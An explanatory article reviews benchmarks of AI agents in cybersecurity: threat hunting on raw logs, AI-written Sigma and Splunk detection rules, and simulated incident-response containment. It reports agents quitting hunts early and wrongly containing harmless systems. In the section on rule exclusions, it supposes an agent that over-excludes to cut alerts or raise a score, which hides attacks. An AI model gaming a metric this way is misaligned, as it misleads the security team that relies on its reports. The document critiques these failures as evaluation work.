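3. **Result.** The search returns 212 matches, nearly all from phones and the company's VPN. The agent removes networks that the same employee has used for months, which leaves three matches. Two belong to an approved expenses service and the third to a hosting company that connected to the clerk's account.
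4. **Revised hypothesis.** Someone controls the clerk's mailbox and wants to redirect her salary. The agent therefore searches the mailbox log for rules that hide messages about pay, and finds one.
5. **Next search.** The same attacker may have other accounts, so the agent looks for the hosting company's addresses across the whole firm. It finds no more.

The agent then has to decide whether to stop. If it had stopped at its first find, it would never have looked for a second victim. If it continues until its budget runs out, the budget determines how thorough the hunt is. A better stopping rule, set in advance, ends the hunt once the agent has searched the sign-in, Graph and mailbox logs for all 40 people and explained every remaining match. Software outside the model can check whether the searches are complete by comparing the list of people and logs with the queries the agent ran. A detection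 engineer may later turn the successful query into a permanent detection rule.

### When a hunt finds nothing

If the first query had returned no matches, it might have been because no tokens were stolen, the attacker waited eleven minutes, the company had deleted the relevant logs, or the agent misspelt a field name. The result would look the same in every case. A hunting agent that treated empty results as the ReAct agents in ALERT-BENCH did would report that the company was safe.

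How much an empty result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the hunt was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the hunt, that an intruder is present, and s the probability that the hunt would find an intruder who was there. If the hunt never reports an intruder who isn't there, then:

P(intruder present, given that the hunt found nothing) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If there is a 10% chance that an intruder is present, a hunt that detects 90% of intruders and finds nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. A hunt that detects only 5% of intruders lowers it to 9.5%, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that intruders are absent.

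A security team can't work out s from its ordinary hunts, because it doesn't know which intruders it missed. A benchmark can measure s because its designers planted the attack. A team can also stage a harmless simulated attack on its own systems and see whether the hunt finds it. A simpler check catches broken queries. If a search that should match every VPN user returns nothing, the query is probably wrong.

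### The Cyber Defense Benchmark

Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, a Californian company that sells AI agents for threat hunting and other security work. The benchmark uses 106 attack procedures from OTRF Security-Datasets, a collection of recorded attacks. A simulator combines them into campaigns, shifts their times and disguises the names of users and machines, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised answers. Each hunt has a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent queries it in SQL, a standard database language, and submits the exact times of the events it considers malicious.

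Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that each hunt allowed 50 queries and began with a "threat briefing". The briefing seems at odds with Chona and colleagues' description of a test without hints, although the agent still had to work out where in the logs to look.

The first results, from April 2026, cover 26 campaigns and five models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No model found every malicious event in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every ATT&CK tactic (an attacker's goal at a given stage, such as stealing passwords). Chona and colleagues regard this as the minimum for a hunting agent that works unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least half of the events in 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did so in none.

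Simbian then published results for 11 models, all of which failed. Black Hat MEA gives the figures for three of them:

| Model | Malicious events found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | $0.19 |

The price is unlikely to deter many companies, since one run a night with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $6,600 a year, far less than a human hunter. The limit of 50 queries was only part of the problem, because some models stopped before reaching it, treating the hunt as complete.

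According to Simbian's press release, Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, which seems to contradict the table. Its highest rate was 63%, for Resource Development, in which attackers prepare the tools and accounts they need (Security Today, 2026). An average over tactics can be far higher than the share of all events detected if a few tactics contain most of the events. For example, a model that finds 20 of 1,000 events in one tactic and 9 of 10 in another averages 46% per tactic but finds less than 3% of all events.

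An agent that flagged one record from each stage of an intrusion would score very badly here but still give a security team enough to start investigating, so the 3.8% doesn't mean that 96% of the attacks would have gone unnoticed. The pass mark is a better guide to usefulness, and the best model still fell short of it in eight tactics.

Chona and colleagues took the correct answers from Sigma rules, so a SIEM running the same rules would presumably have flagged most of these events without any AI. This makes the models' low recall look worse. Relying on Sigma rules also limits what the test can show about hunting, whose purpose is to find attackers whom the rules miss. If an agent found a malicious event that no Sigma rule covered, it would probably get no credit.

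Simbian's release and the paper's abstract don't give the share of flags that were wrong, so a buyer can't tell from them how many harmless events a hunter would have had to check for each malicious one.

The results are also about six months old. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that the 11 models included Claude Opus 4.7, which did no better than its predecessor. It is still unclear how well models released since then hunt without guidance. Kassianik and colleagues tested newer models in July on Splunk's guided questions. The models scored well, but the researchers describe the test as closer to follow-up analysis than to reconstructing an incident from scratch.

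### What a lead changes

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), who all work for the security company Legion Security, present a benchmark that does give the agent a lead. They simulate businesses with thousands of employees and hundreds of thousands of log events, and insert attacks from a library of 74 scenarios. They also add harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as late-night work, logins from abroad and bulk copying of files. The agent receives a short alert, such as a notice that a certain employee got a suspicious email at a certain minute, and has to work out the rest.

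In five different configurations, the agent found 82% to 88% of the indicators of compromise, meaning the addresses, domains and links that the attacker used. However, 28% to 39% of the indicators it reported had nothing to do with the attack. A responder who blocked every reported indicator could easily cut off a legitimate supplier.

The amount of data had little effect on performance. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events in one company, the ReAct agent's recall fell from 88% to 86% and its precision from 69% to 65%. An agent that starts from a known mailbox can ignore most of the log, however long it is, but a hunter without that lead cannot. The agents did worse on longer attacks, reaching 96% to 97% of the expected conclusions when attacks lasted hours but 86% to 91% when they lasted several days.

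The gap between LEGION and the Cyber Defense Benchmark can't be attributed to the lead alone, because one test counts indicators in a written report, the other counts log events by their exact times, and the logs and the agents' tools also differ. *SecRespond* (2026) offers a comparison within a single benchmark. Its agents investigate and repair ten compromised cloud servers, each preserved as it was after the attack. They could identify the problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to search the disk for anything else. Because the agents and servers were the same in both cases, the lead is a more convincing explanation here.

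*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft product, an agent that starts from an existing security incident and looks for parts of the attack that the alerts missed. It gathers evidence for and against each hypothesis. In an offline test on hidden malicious activity, the agent scored an F1 of 0.78 with GPT-5.4 and 0.66 with the older GPT-4.1.

Over 120 days of real use, the agent raised new alerts for about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and its precision was 80.1%, based on customer feedback. Like other field data, these figures do not measure recall.

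### Fixed workflows and selected data

Some tests described as threat hunting leave out most of the search. *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (2025) introduces CyberTeam, a benchmark with 452,293 items and 30 tasks for blue teams, the people who defend a network. The model starts from a threat log and follows a set order, from identifying who is behind the threat to choosing a response, with functions provided for each task. This tests whether a model can carry out the steps of an analysis in a sensible order, but someone has already found the threat and decided what the steps are. The paper acknowledges that strict procedures can make a model less adaptable when the logs are unstructured or the attack is new.

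In other designs, software selects the data that the language model receives. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from several universities built around Splunk. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct normal network traffic, scores how unusual each connection is. A second program, trained by trial and error with rewards, decides how to treat the traffic. Only high-priority connections go to ChatGPT, and the system then checks the suspicious ones in Splunk.

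The filter saves money and spares the model a great deal of irrelevant text. It also limits what the model can find:

recall of the whole system = share of attacks that pass the filter × share of those that the model recognises

If the filter passes 70% of attacks to the model and the model recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 67%. Someone who tested the model only on the filtered traffic would report 95%. In the clerk's case, the attacker used her token to connect to Microsoft's cloud from a hosting company. Those connections never crossed her employer's network, so a filter there could not have passed them to the model.

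In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026), an independent researcher, applies language models to insider threats, in which employees endanger their own organisation. Flynt simulated 51 days at a company with three such employees. One carelessly leaves a password or key in the description of a code change. Another, who is disgruntled, reads other departments' work tickets and is active at odd hours. The third steals data. The simulation produced 2,904 records, of which 106 came from the suspicious behaviour.

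That is one record in 27, compared with about one in 19,600 in the UAT4356 scenario. The agent reads the records in seven-day windows, long enough to contain the thief's three-day routine of copying files, compressing them and moving the archive to a cloud folder or a removable drive. The record of the last step includes the day the copying began, and login records flag new devices and abnormal addresses. A real hunter would usually have to discover this information.

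Eight of the ten models had the same F1 in triage, 0.80. With three people to find, an agent gets that score by naming two of them and nobody else. This fits another of Flynt's findings, that a rule requiring two separate signals before escalation excluded the careless employee, who left only one. A better model couldn't have corrected this, because the rule was part of the workflow.

On final verdicts, some of the same eight models scored 1.0 and others 0.80. The most revealing case was a phone scam in which the attacker calls an employee and then logs in to that employee's account, so the log shows the victim's name. The stronger models cleared the employee, while the weaker ones noticed the attack but blamed the victim. Among models with equally accurate verdicts, the rate of false alarms on ordinary activity differed by a factor of about a hundred.

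Flynt also varied the prompts. Structured instructions let smaller models recognise the phone scam and piece together the thief's file trail. With looser instructions, all the models he tested made up names for the behaviours they reported. Strict scoring would mark those answers wrong even where the reasoning was sound, so he recommends scoring a model's reasoning separately from how well it follows the prompt.

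### Is it fair to test an agent alone?

Simbian ran the models in a simple ReAct loop, without guidance from a human hunter. One can object that hardly anyone would hunt this way. A human hunter might know, for example, that payday is on Friday and that the finance department has just changed its VPN, and could tell the agent in one sentence to check finance staff's sign-ins first. On this view, the benchmark measures how well the models hunt without the guidance they would usually get in practice.

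Simbian makes the related argument that models need a "harness", meaning software that supplies context about users and machines, structures the investigation and keeps the agent from stopping early. The argument is plausible, and the gains from structured prompts in OrgForge-IT support it. But Simbian sells such software, so it benefits when models fail without it. It claims 95% accuracy for its customers but doesn't define accuracy or give the number of cases. The definition matters because, in the earlier example of a SOC with 20 real alerts in 10,000, a tool that called every alert harmless would be 99.8% accurate.

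Chona and colleagues set their pass mark for unsupervised hunting, so a vendor that promises this should expect its agent to be tested on raw logs without human help. But the results are poor evidence against an assistant that a hunter directs. To judge such an assistant, researchers would have to give some hunters the tool and others only a SIEM, then compare what they find in the same logs. They would also learn how hard the task is for people. Simbian's release compares the models only with each other, so its results don't show whether a human expert limited to 50 queries would have passed.

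Guided tests can also overstate an assistant's ability, because their designers know where the attack is and the hints always point toward it. A human hunter's hunches are often wrong, and an agent told to look for stolen tokens may look for nothing else until it reaches its limit, while someone copies the customer database.

### Which hunting tasks to delegate

The best-supported use of an AI agent in threat hunting is following a lead from a person or an alert. If a hunter has found one suspicious sign-in, an agent with read-only tools can look for the same address in other accounts and trace what the session did. The results from LEGION and Microsoft suggest the agent will find much of the attack. Someone still has to check its list of indicators before anybody blocks an address, because roughly a third of those LEGION reported were wrong.

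A team can also let an agent translate a hunter's hypothesis into queries, run them over several logs and sort the matches, as in the third step of the clerk's hunt. The high scores on Splunk's questions support this, though some models could answer many of them from memory. The hunter should see the queries as well as the answer, because a query with a mistyped field name can return no matches even when the logs contain signs of an attack.

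The evidence doesn't support letting an agent choose where to look, decide when the hunt is finished or declare a network free of intruders. A company could still have an agent hunt unaided every night as an extra, if it first measures how many false reports it gets and doesn't take an empty report as evidence that the network is free of intruders.

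## Tests of detection rules written by AI

Analysts can turn a query that found an intruder into a detection rule that runs repeatedly, for example every five minutes. Language models can draft such rules from a short description or a threat report, and the drafts are usually well formed. But in the published tests, many drafts caught only part of the attack they were meant to detect, and no study measured how many false alerts they would raise on a company's working network.

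### The parts of a Sigma rule

Windows comes with curl, a program that downloads files from web addresses. If the address begins with "file:///", curl instead reads a file from the computer's own disk, which is an unusual way to open a file. The Sigma rule below raises an alert when someone does this. *Sigma-Hunter* (Davaslioglu and Kompella, 2026) uses a fuller version of the rule as a test case.

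```yaml
title: Local file read with curl
status: experimental
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection_img:
    Image|endswith: '\curl.exe'
  selection_cli:
    CommandLine|contains: 'file:///'
  condition: all of selection_*
falsepositives:
  - Scripts written by administrators
level: medium
```

The title and status are for the people who maintain the rule. The "logsource" block names the records to search, here the ones Windows creates whenever a program starts. If a company doesn't collect these records, the rule never fires, and nobody gets an error message.

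The "detection" block has two selections, and the condition requires both. One matches programs whose path ends in "\curl.exe", and the other matches commands that contain "file:///". The last two fields list possible causes of false alarms and the alert's severity for the analyst, and don't affect what the rule matches.

This version would miss a copy of curl renamed "update.exe". The original rule also checks the name stored inside the program file, which renaming doesn't change.

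### From a threat report to a deployed rule

Suppose a detection engineer reads Microsoft's report on Storm-2755, the group that hid messages about pay from its victims. The report lists the attackers' addresses, but attackers can rent new ones within minutes. Their behaviour is harder to change, so the engineer instead extracts the pattern of a login soon followed by the creation of an inbox rule that hides messages containing "bank".

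She then checks that the company collects the mailbox log and that the log includes the words in each new inbox rule. Next, she drafts the detection rule and compiles it, which means translating it into the SIEM's query language. She tests it on records of the attack and on weeks of normal activity, and a colleague reviews it. After deployment, she tunes the rule when it flags harmless activity and retires it when the company changes its mail system or a better rule covers the same behaviour.

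Models already have trouble reading threat reports, before they write any rules. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Microsoft, built a benchmark from the daily work of the company's threat intelligence analysts. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models they had trained further on threat reports. The models had to decide which of 488 articles deserved analysis, find further sources, and extract 1,310 technical indicators and 1,565 attacker techniques.

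The models recognised most of the useful articles but also accepted many useless ones. They wrote coherent accounts of how an incident began, but all four struggled to match the attackers' behaviour to the right ATT&CK techniques. If a rule has the wrong technique number, a team that uses these tags to check its coverage may believe it can detect something that it can't. GPT-4o and o3-mini are old, but newer models haven't solved this problem.

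### Where agents lose points

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents on turning a threat report into a finished draft of a detection rule. The four researchers, who all work for Microsoft, carried out attacks in an isolated part of Microsoft's cloud and recorded one to three days of telemetry, including harmless activity. The benchmark has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux computers, 17 on Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) and 8 on cloud accounts.

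In each task, the agent receives a goal, such as detecting a certain way of scheduling a command. It can search 37 threat reports, the ATT&CK catalogue, existing Sigma rules and 12 kinds of logs. It must submit a Sigma rule and a working query in KQL, Microsoft's query language.

The researchers tested 16 configurations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.637 out of 1, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.624. The best OpenAI configuration, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort, scored 0.572, and o4-mini came last with 0.360. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 0.562 to 0.712, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

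On a scale of 100 points, Claude Opus 4.6 lost its points as follows:

| Part of the work | Points available | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining relevant threat reports | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Naming the right ATT&CK techniques | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Choosing the right logs | 10 | 1.8 |
| Running at least two successful queries | 5 | 0.7 |
| Quality of the final rule and query | 65 | 27.8 |

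The agent usually found the right logs but often wrote a poor rule for them. For example, one task was to detect people who pass commands to "at", a Linux program that runs them later. The agent got full marks for naming the technique, choosing the logs and running queries, but its final query had an F1 score of only 0.35. The query joined three conditions with "or", and one of them matched every use of "at", including harmless ones.

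The Sigma rule it submitted with this query may have the opposite fault. The rule requires the program to be "at" and the command line to contain one of three strings. The string meant to catch commands piped to "at" includes the pipe symbol. On Linux, the shell normally handles the pipe, so the symbol may appear only in the shell's record and not in the record for "at". Testing the rule on telemetry would show whether it catches these commands, which depends on how the logging software records them. But the benchmark runs only the KQL query. Another model, GPT-5-Mini, grades the Sigma rule by reading it, and gave this one 0.61.

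Across all models, the average score was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 on cloud accounts. The cloud tasks require an agent to connect events from several logs, such as when someone creates an administrative group and later adds users to it. The researchers rated all eight cloud tasks as hard, while many of the Linux tasks involve a single step, so the gap doesn't show that cloud logs themselves are harder.

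Some of the help the researchers tried had less effect than the total scores suggest. Removing the threat reports lowered five models' scores by 0.08 to 0.15. Part of that drop was automatic, because an agent without reports loses the points for finding them. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the reports are essential for good rules, but the mark for the final rule fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Written guidance from experts raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to GPT-5. With the guidance, GPT-5-Mini named techniques better but was no more likely to run two successful queries.

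All the models date from before March 2026, so current ones may do better. The telemetry comes only from Microsoft's products and covers three days, which is too short to show how a rule performs on payday or during a monthly software update.

### Valid syntax

Four measures describe how good a detection rule is: whether its syntax is valid, how closely it resembles a reference rule, whether it detects the attack, and how many false alerts it raises on a real network. Papers on AI-written rules often cover only some of these. A rule can do well on the first two and still be useless because it misses the attack or raises too many false alerts.

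*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, a system designed to write rules in the correct form. The researchers, from Concordia University and the telecommunications company Ericsson, released it in August 2026. AutoSigma splits the attack in a threat report into single steps and looks for the most similar existing rules in SigmaHQ's collection. A language model uses these rules as templates for a draft, which a second model criticises for up to five rounds.

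AutoSigma wrote detection rules from five reports on the hacking group APT41. A standard Sigma tool could convert all the rules it wrote with GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B, and 76% of those it wrote with a small model that runs on a local computer. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues define a valid rule as one that also detects at least one relevant malicious event, which the conversion tool doesn't check because it doesn't run rules on any events.

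Davaslioglu and Kompella show that a rule with valid syntax can still have faulty detection logic. They gave models the curl rule's description and some hints. The open-weight model gpt-oss 20B left out the selection that limits the rule to curl. Its version had perfect syntax and used a suitable field, but it would match any program whose command line contains "file:///", such as a browser opening a saved page. Across the whole test, Gemma 3 4B averaged 7.6 out of 10 for syntax and 3.8 for detection logic.

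### Resemblance to a reference rule

RulePilot turns an analyst's description into a query for Splunk's SIEM. It plans the query in a simpler notation, translates the plan into Splunk's language, and checks and revises the result. In *RulePilot*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared its output with Splunk's own rules. The system first appeared in November 2025. Most of the researchers are at universities in Singapore and China, and one works for NCS, a Singaporean technology company that helped fund the work.

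RulePilot with GPT-4o scored 63.5 out of 100 on METEOR, compared with 38.7 for GPT-4o alone. METEOR was designed for translations and measures word overlap, which is a poor guide to what a rule does. Two rules with different wording may catch the same attack. Changing one "and" to "or" can make a rule match thousands of harmless records but barely lowers its score, a problem that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with summaries of threat reports, where a sparse summary outscored a detailed one that analysts preferred.

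A language model can instead judge resemblance by meaning. Davaslioglu and Kompella used one to evaluate Sigma-Hunter, a pair of models they trained on SigmaHQ's rules and released in October 2026. Both researchers work for Nexcepta, a Maryland company. The US Navy partly funded the project. The models run on local computers, so they suit military sites with no internet connection.

The smaller Sigma-Hunter model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 8.17 out of 10 on 188 rules kept out of its training. The same model scored 4.61 before training, and gpt-oss 20B, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 7.88. The improvement from training is large enough to be convincing, but the lead over gpt-oss 20B is less convincing because gpt-oss 20B also judged the answers. It may have favoured its own answers, but it also compared each answer with a SigmaHQ rule, and this may have helped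 Sigma-Hunter, which was trained on thousands of those rules.

The prompts also included field names, sample values and the condition from the reference rule. An engineer who can supply these has already worked out most of the rule. The test therefore shows that a small model can assemble a rule from such details, but not that it can work out what to look for.

### Detection of the attack

Wang and colleagues also carried out 61 small simulated attacks on a Windows 10 machine, collected 229,968 log records and searched them in Splunk using RulePilot's rules. RulePilot found every attack record in four of 13 ATT&CK tactics. It found 45% of the attack records for credential theft, and everything it flagged there was malicious. For privilege escalation it found 21%, while GPT-4o without RulePilot found none.

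The failures were attributed to descriptions that leave out the key behaviour. One description covered malware that starts a harmless program in a suspended state and replaces its contents, but never named this technique, process hollowing. An experienced engineer would recognise it and know which records to check.

Wang and colleagues attribute RulePilot's lead over GPT-4o to its ability to search Splunk while it revises a rule. They don't describe a separate set of logs for revision, so RulePilot may have tuned its rules on the same logs used to score them. If so, the rules would probably do worse on another network.

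*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-written rules with human-written ones. All seven researchers work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection and developed ADÉ, the agent they tested. They removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's knowledge base, gave the agent a malicious email that the removed rule would have caught, and asked it to write a new rule. Then they ran the new rule and the removed one on about 45,000 emails that customers and others had submitted for analysis over 14 days.

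They list 18 rules but publish results for 11. Added together, the human-written rules flagged malicious emails 3,345 times and the AI's rules 740 times. Three of the comparisons show how much the results vary:

| Rule | Malicious emails flagged (human / AI) | Harmless emails flagged (human / AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 35 | 1 / 0 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 6 | 40 / 0 |
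| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 / 116 | 2 / 16 |

As Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the human engineers, because they had studied many attacks and ADÉ had only one email to work from. The agent tended to copy details of that sample into its rules. For example, one rule fires only if the attachment contains the recipient's email address, a condition missing from the human-written rule printed beside it.

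Their quality score hides the problem. It is the average of a rule's precision and the share of its flagged emails that are malicious and that no other rule caught. If TP is the number of malicious emails the rule flags, U the number of those that no other rule flags, and FP the number of harmless emails it flags, then:

score = ½ × (TP / (TP + FP) + U / (TP + FP))

Bertiger and colleagues' score for detection rules doesn't count the attacks that a rule missed. As a result, the AI's voicemail rule scored 0.917 although it caught only 6 malicious emails, while the human-written rule caught 304 and scored 0.826. The researchers left out recall because nobody knows how many attacks a rule should have caught, but they could have compared each pair of rules on the malicious emails that either one found.

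AutoSigma's evaluation has a different bias. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues measure what share of the addresses, file fingerprints and other indicators in a report appears in the new rules, which is about 95% with the larger models. Bertiger and colleagues treat direct matches on such values as a weakness, because attackers can easily change them. AutoSigma's rules also include dozens of ATT&CK techniques that the five APT41 reports never mention. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues count these as extra coverage, but they didn't run the rules on any logs to check whether they detect the techniques.

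### False alerts on a real network

The AI's email rules flagged 16 harmless emails, compared with 66 for the human-written rules. But they also flagged far fewer emails overall, and both sets had almost the same precision, about 98%. These figures don't predict how many false alerts a company would get, because people mostly submit emails for analysis when they look suspicious, and an ordinary mailbox has a much higher share of harmless emails.

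The other evaluations provide even less evidence:

| Study | Valid syntax | Resemblance | Detection | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Graded by a model | None | Query run on recorded attacks | Isolated test network |
| Wang and colleagues | Splunk's syntax check | Word overlap | 61 simulated attacks | One test machine |
| Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues | Conversion tool | Human-written rules and reports | None | None |
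| Davaslioglu and Kompella | Structural checks | Graded by a model | None | None |
| Bertiger and colleagues | Syntax check | None | Labelled emails | Submitted emails |

Even if each rule rarely raises a false alert, a large set of rules can produce many. AutoSigma wrote an average of 21 rules for each report in a set of cloud security blogs. A team that gave it five reports a week would have about 5,500 new rules after a year. If each rule raised one false alert a month, analysts would receive about 180 a day.

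### Why a second model's approval is not enough

In AutoSigma, criticism from a second model raised the share of valid rules from about 86% to 100% with the larger models, so it is useful for correcting a rule's form. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues state that this criticism isn't designed to handle hallucinations, such as an invented field name.

A second model used to check a detection rule works from the same text as the first and may make the same mistakes. It usually has no access to the company's logs, which could show, for example, that a field is empty on half the laptops or that the payroll department runs an unusual script every Friday. *GRIDAI* (2025), a paper on rules for detecting network intrusions, also describes the value of self-correction as uncertain for complex tasks.

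One of RulePilot's own examples shows that human review can also miss errors. Wang and colleagues print an expert-reviewed comparison of queries that RulePilot and GPT-4o wrote to detect someone creating a login profile on Amazon's cloud and then using it. They criticise GPT-4o's query for not connecting the two events. RulePilot's query is meant to connect them, but it first keeps only rows whose event name is both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin". Each row has only one event name, so the query as printed can never return anything. Running it on one recorded attack would have revealed the error.

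The model judge and a human expert agreed closely on which of two rules was better, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the expert had helped refine the judge's instructions, and the two could agree on which rule was better even if neither rule worked.

ADÉ has a sounder check. It runs each draft rule on the original malicious email and on past messages, then uses the results to revise the rule. A human reviewer still has to approve it.

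### How to release an AI-written rule

RulePilot took 78 seconds and six cents to write a rule with GPT-4o, and ADÉ's rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 each. A team can therefore easily produce more rules than it can check. Davaslioglu and Kompella expect an analyst to compare each draft with the available logs, run it on past data, tune it and submit it for review. A careful release adds a silent trial and a way back:

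1. The team stores the rule in version control, software that keeps every earlier version, together with the threat report, the model's name, the test results and the name of whoever approves it.
2. Software replays past telemetry through the rule. The data should include the attack, some variants that the model hasn't seen, and at least a month of normal activity. A rule that misses the attack goes back to the engineer, even if it raises no false alerts.
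3. The rule runs on live data in silence. Its matches go to a list that the detection engineer checks, and analysts receive no alerts.
4. A person reviews the rule together with its matches. The reviewer should also ask what small change by the attacker would escape it.
5. The team deploys the rule and sets a limit on alerts per hour. If the rule exceeds the limit, the previous version returns. For a new rule, the alerts go back to the engineer's list.

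Whether an agent may carry out the last step itself is a question of its permissions.

The longer a silent trial runs without a false alert, the stronger the evidence that the rule rarely raises them. If a rule raises no false alerts in n days, and such alerts come at random, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n a day. That limit is one a day after three days and one every ten days after 30 days, by which time the trial has also covered a payday and a monthly update.

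A month may be too long when attackers are already using a new technique. In that case, the engineer can check the list every few hours during the trial, so the company gets some protection before analysts have to deal with false alarms. The engineer should still run the replay for an urgent rule, because it takes little time and a rule that can't match anything gives the company false confidence.

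### How an exclusion can hide an attack

Engineers usually tune a rule by adding an exclusion, a condition that makes the rule ignore certain records. Suppose the stolen-session rule from the clerk's case raises 20 false alerts a week because of the company's expenses service. An agent asked to reduce these alerts finds that the requests behind them all come from a large hosting company, so it excludes all of the hosting company's addresses. The false alerts stop, but an attacker can now rent a server from the hosting company and use a stolen session without setting off the rule.

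If a rule excluded too much, analysts would not see the mistake on their screens, and the weekly report would show an improvement. An agent that tunes rules to raise a score like the one Bertiger and colleagues use has another reason to exclude too much, because a rule gets a perfect 1.0 if it flags only one email, as long as that email is malicious and no other rule catches it.

A safer exclusion would cover only the expenses service's own application ID and the few addresses it uses. It should also expire after, say, 90 days, so that someone has to justify it again. After every change, the team should replay both the recorded attack and a version launched from the hosting company's addresses, because the original recording might still trigger the rule even if the exclusion hides attacks from those addresses. Hunters can also check a sample of the records that each exclusion hides.

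If nobody does any of this, the exclusion may stay in place for months. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days and discovers the mistake after four months may be unable to find out who got in during the first month.

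## Simulated tests of incident response decisions

An agent that makes a mistake in the benchmarks for triage, hunting and rule writing loses points, but one that responds to incidents can take a working server offline, so it has to decide whether the evidence justifies acting now. *OpenSec*, a simulation from January 2026, measured this decision directly. The four models it tested identified the real threat whenever they acted, but in 45% to 82.5% of trials they also took containment action against something harmless.

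### Containment under a deadline

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates a phishing attack that unfolds while the defender investigates. The attacker is a language model restricted to a fixed series of stages, in which it sends an email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, opens data and tries to send it out. The defending agent has 15 steps, and at each one it can search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its report.

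Each model had 40 trials, all containing a real attack, so some containment was always right. Barnes, who works at Arc Intelligence, uses "false positive rate" in an unusual sense, to mean the share of trials with at least one wrong containment. The fourth column below is the third divided by the second.

| Model | Trials with any containment | Trials with a wrong containment | Wrong, among trials with containment | Average step of first containment |
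|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |

Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated, meaning that its actions partly match the strength of its evidence, and GPT-5.2 as uncalibrated. The gap looks much smaller in the fourth column. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 37.5% of trials, which kept its errors down but left the attacker free to continue. When it did act, its error rate was about the same as that of DeepSeek 3.2, which acted far more often. The simulator's scoring doesn't penalize failing to contain an attack, so it can't distinguish good judgement from passivity.

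The four models fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. About 30% of each model's actions were wrong, whether it acted early or late.

These results are nine months old and cover one kind of attack. The paper reports 20 standard-difficulty test scenarios in one place and 40 in another, so some of the 40 trials may repeat a scenario. Barnes also did not test human analysts on the same cases.

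### One permitted action

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested agents on a small simulated company network against an attacker that imitated DarkSide, the ransomware used against Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for connections to the attacker's control server, and another for data leaving the company. The agents could intervene only by blocking a network address and port. Brazilian public research funding supported the work.

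The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. In each of the five failures, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. Four of those failures happened because the software rejected the model's final answer, which wasn't in the required format.

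All 13 blocks targeted the attacker's server. In one trial, the company's monitoring traffic went to the same address through a different port, and GPT-5.2 blocked only the port the attacker was using. Barbieri and colleagues ran no trials without an attack, so the results don't show how often an agent would wrongly contain legitimate activity, and one that would also block a routine software update could have earned the same score.

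### Plans for a whole recovery

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) had a model plan the entire response. They divided recovery into six stages: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, hardening the system and restoring service. The model can propose any action in words, from a single command to a long procedure.

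They trained a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for an organisation to run itself, on 68,000 incidents and responses. At each step the model proposes three actions, simulates how the recovery would continue after each, and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. An action counts as hallucinated if it makes no progress:

J(s) − E[J(s′)] = 0

Here J(s) is the expected number of steps left from the current state s, and s′ is the state after the action. The definition does not distinguish between running a pointless log search and isolating a healthy payroll server, since neither brings recovery closer.

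The test used recorded logs from 25 attacks and five false alarms. The small model's plans took an average of 13.5 steps, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three larger models from 2025. An action with unnecessary parts counted as two steps. Recovery failed in 3.0% of the small model's cases and 3.3% of Gemini's. The averages combine attacks and false alarms, so they don't show how often a model would have contained something harmless.

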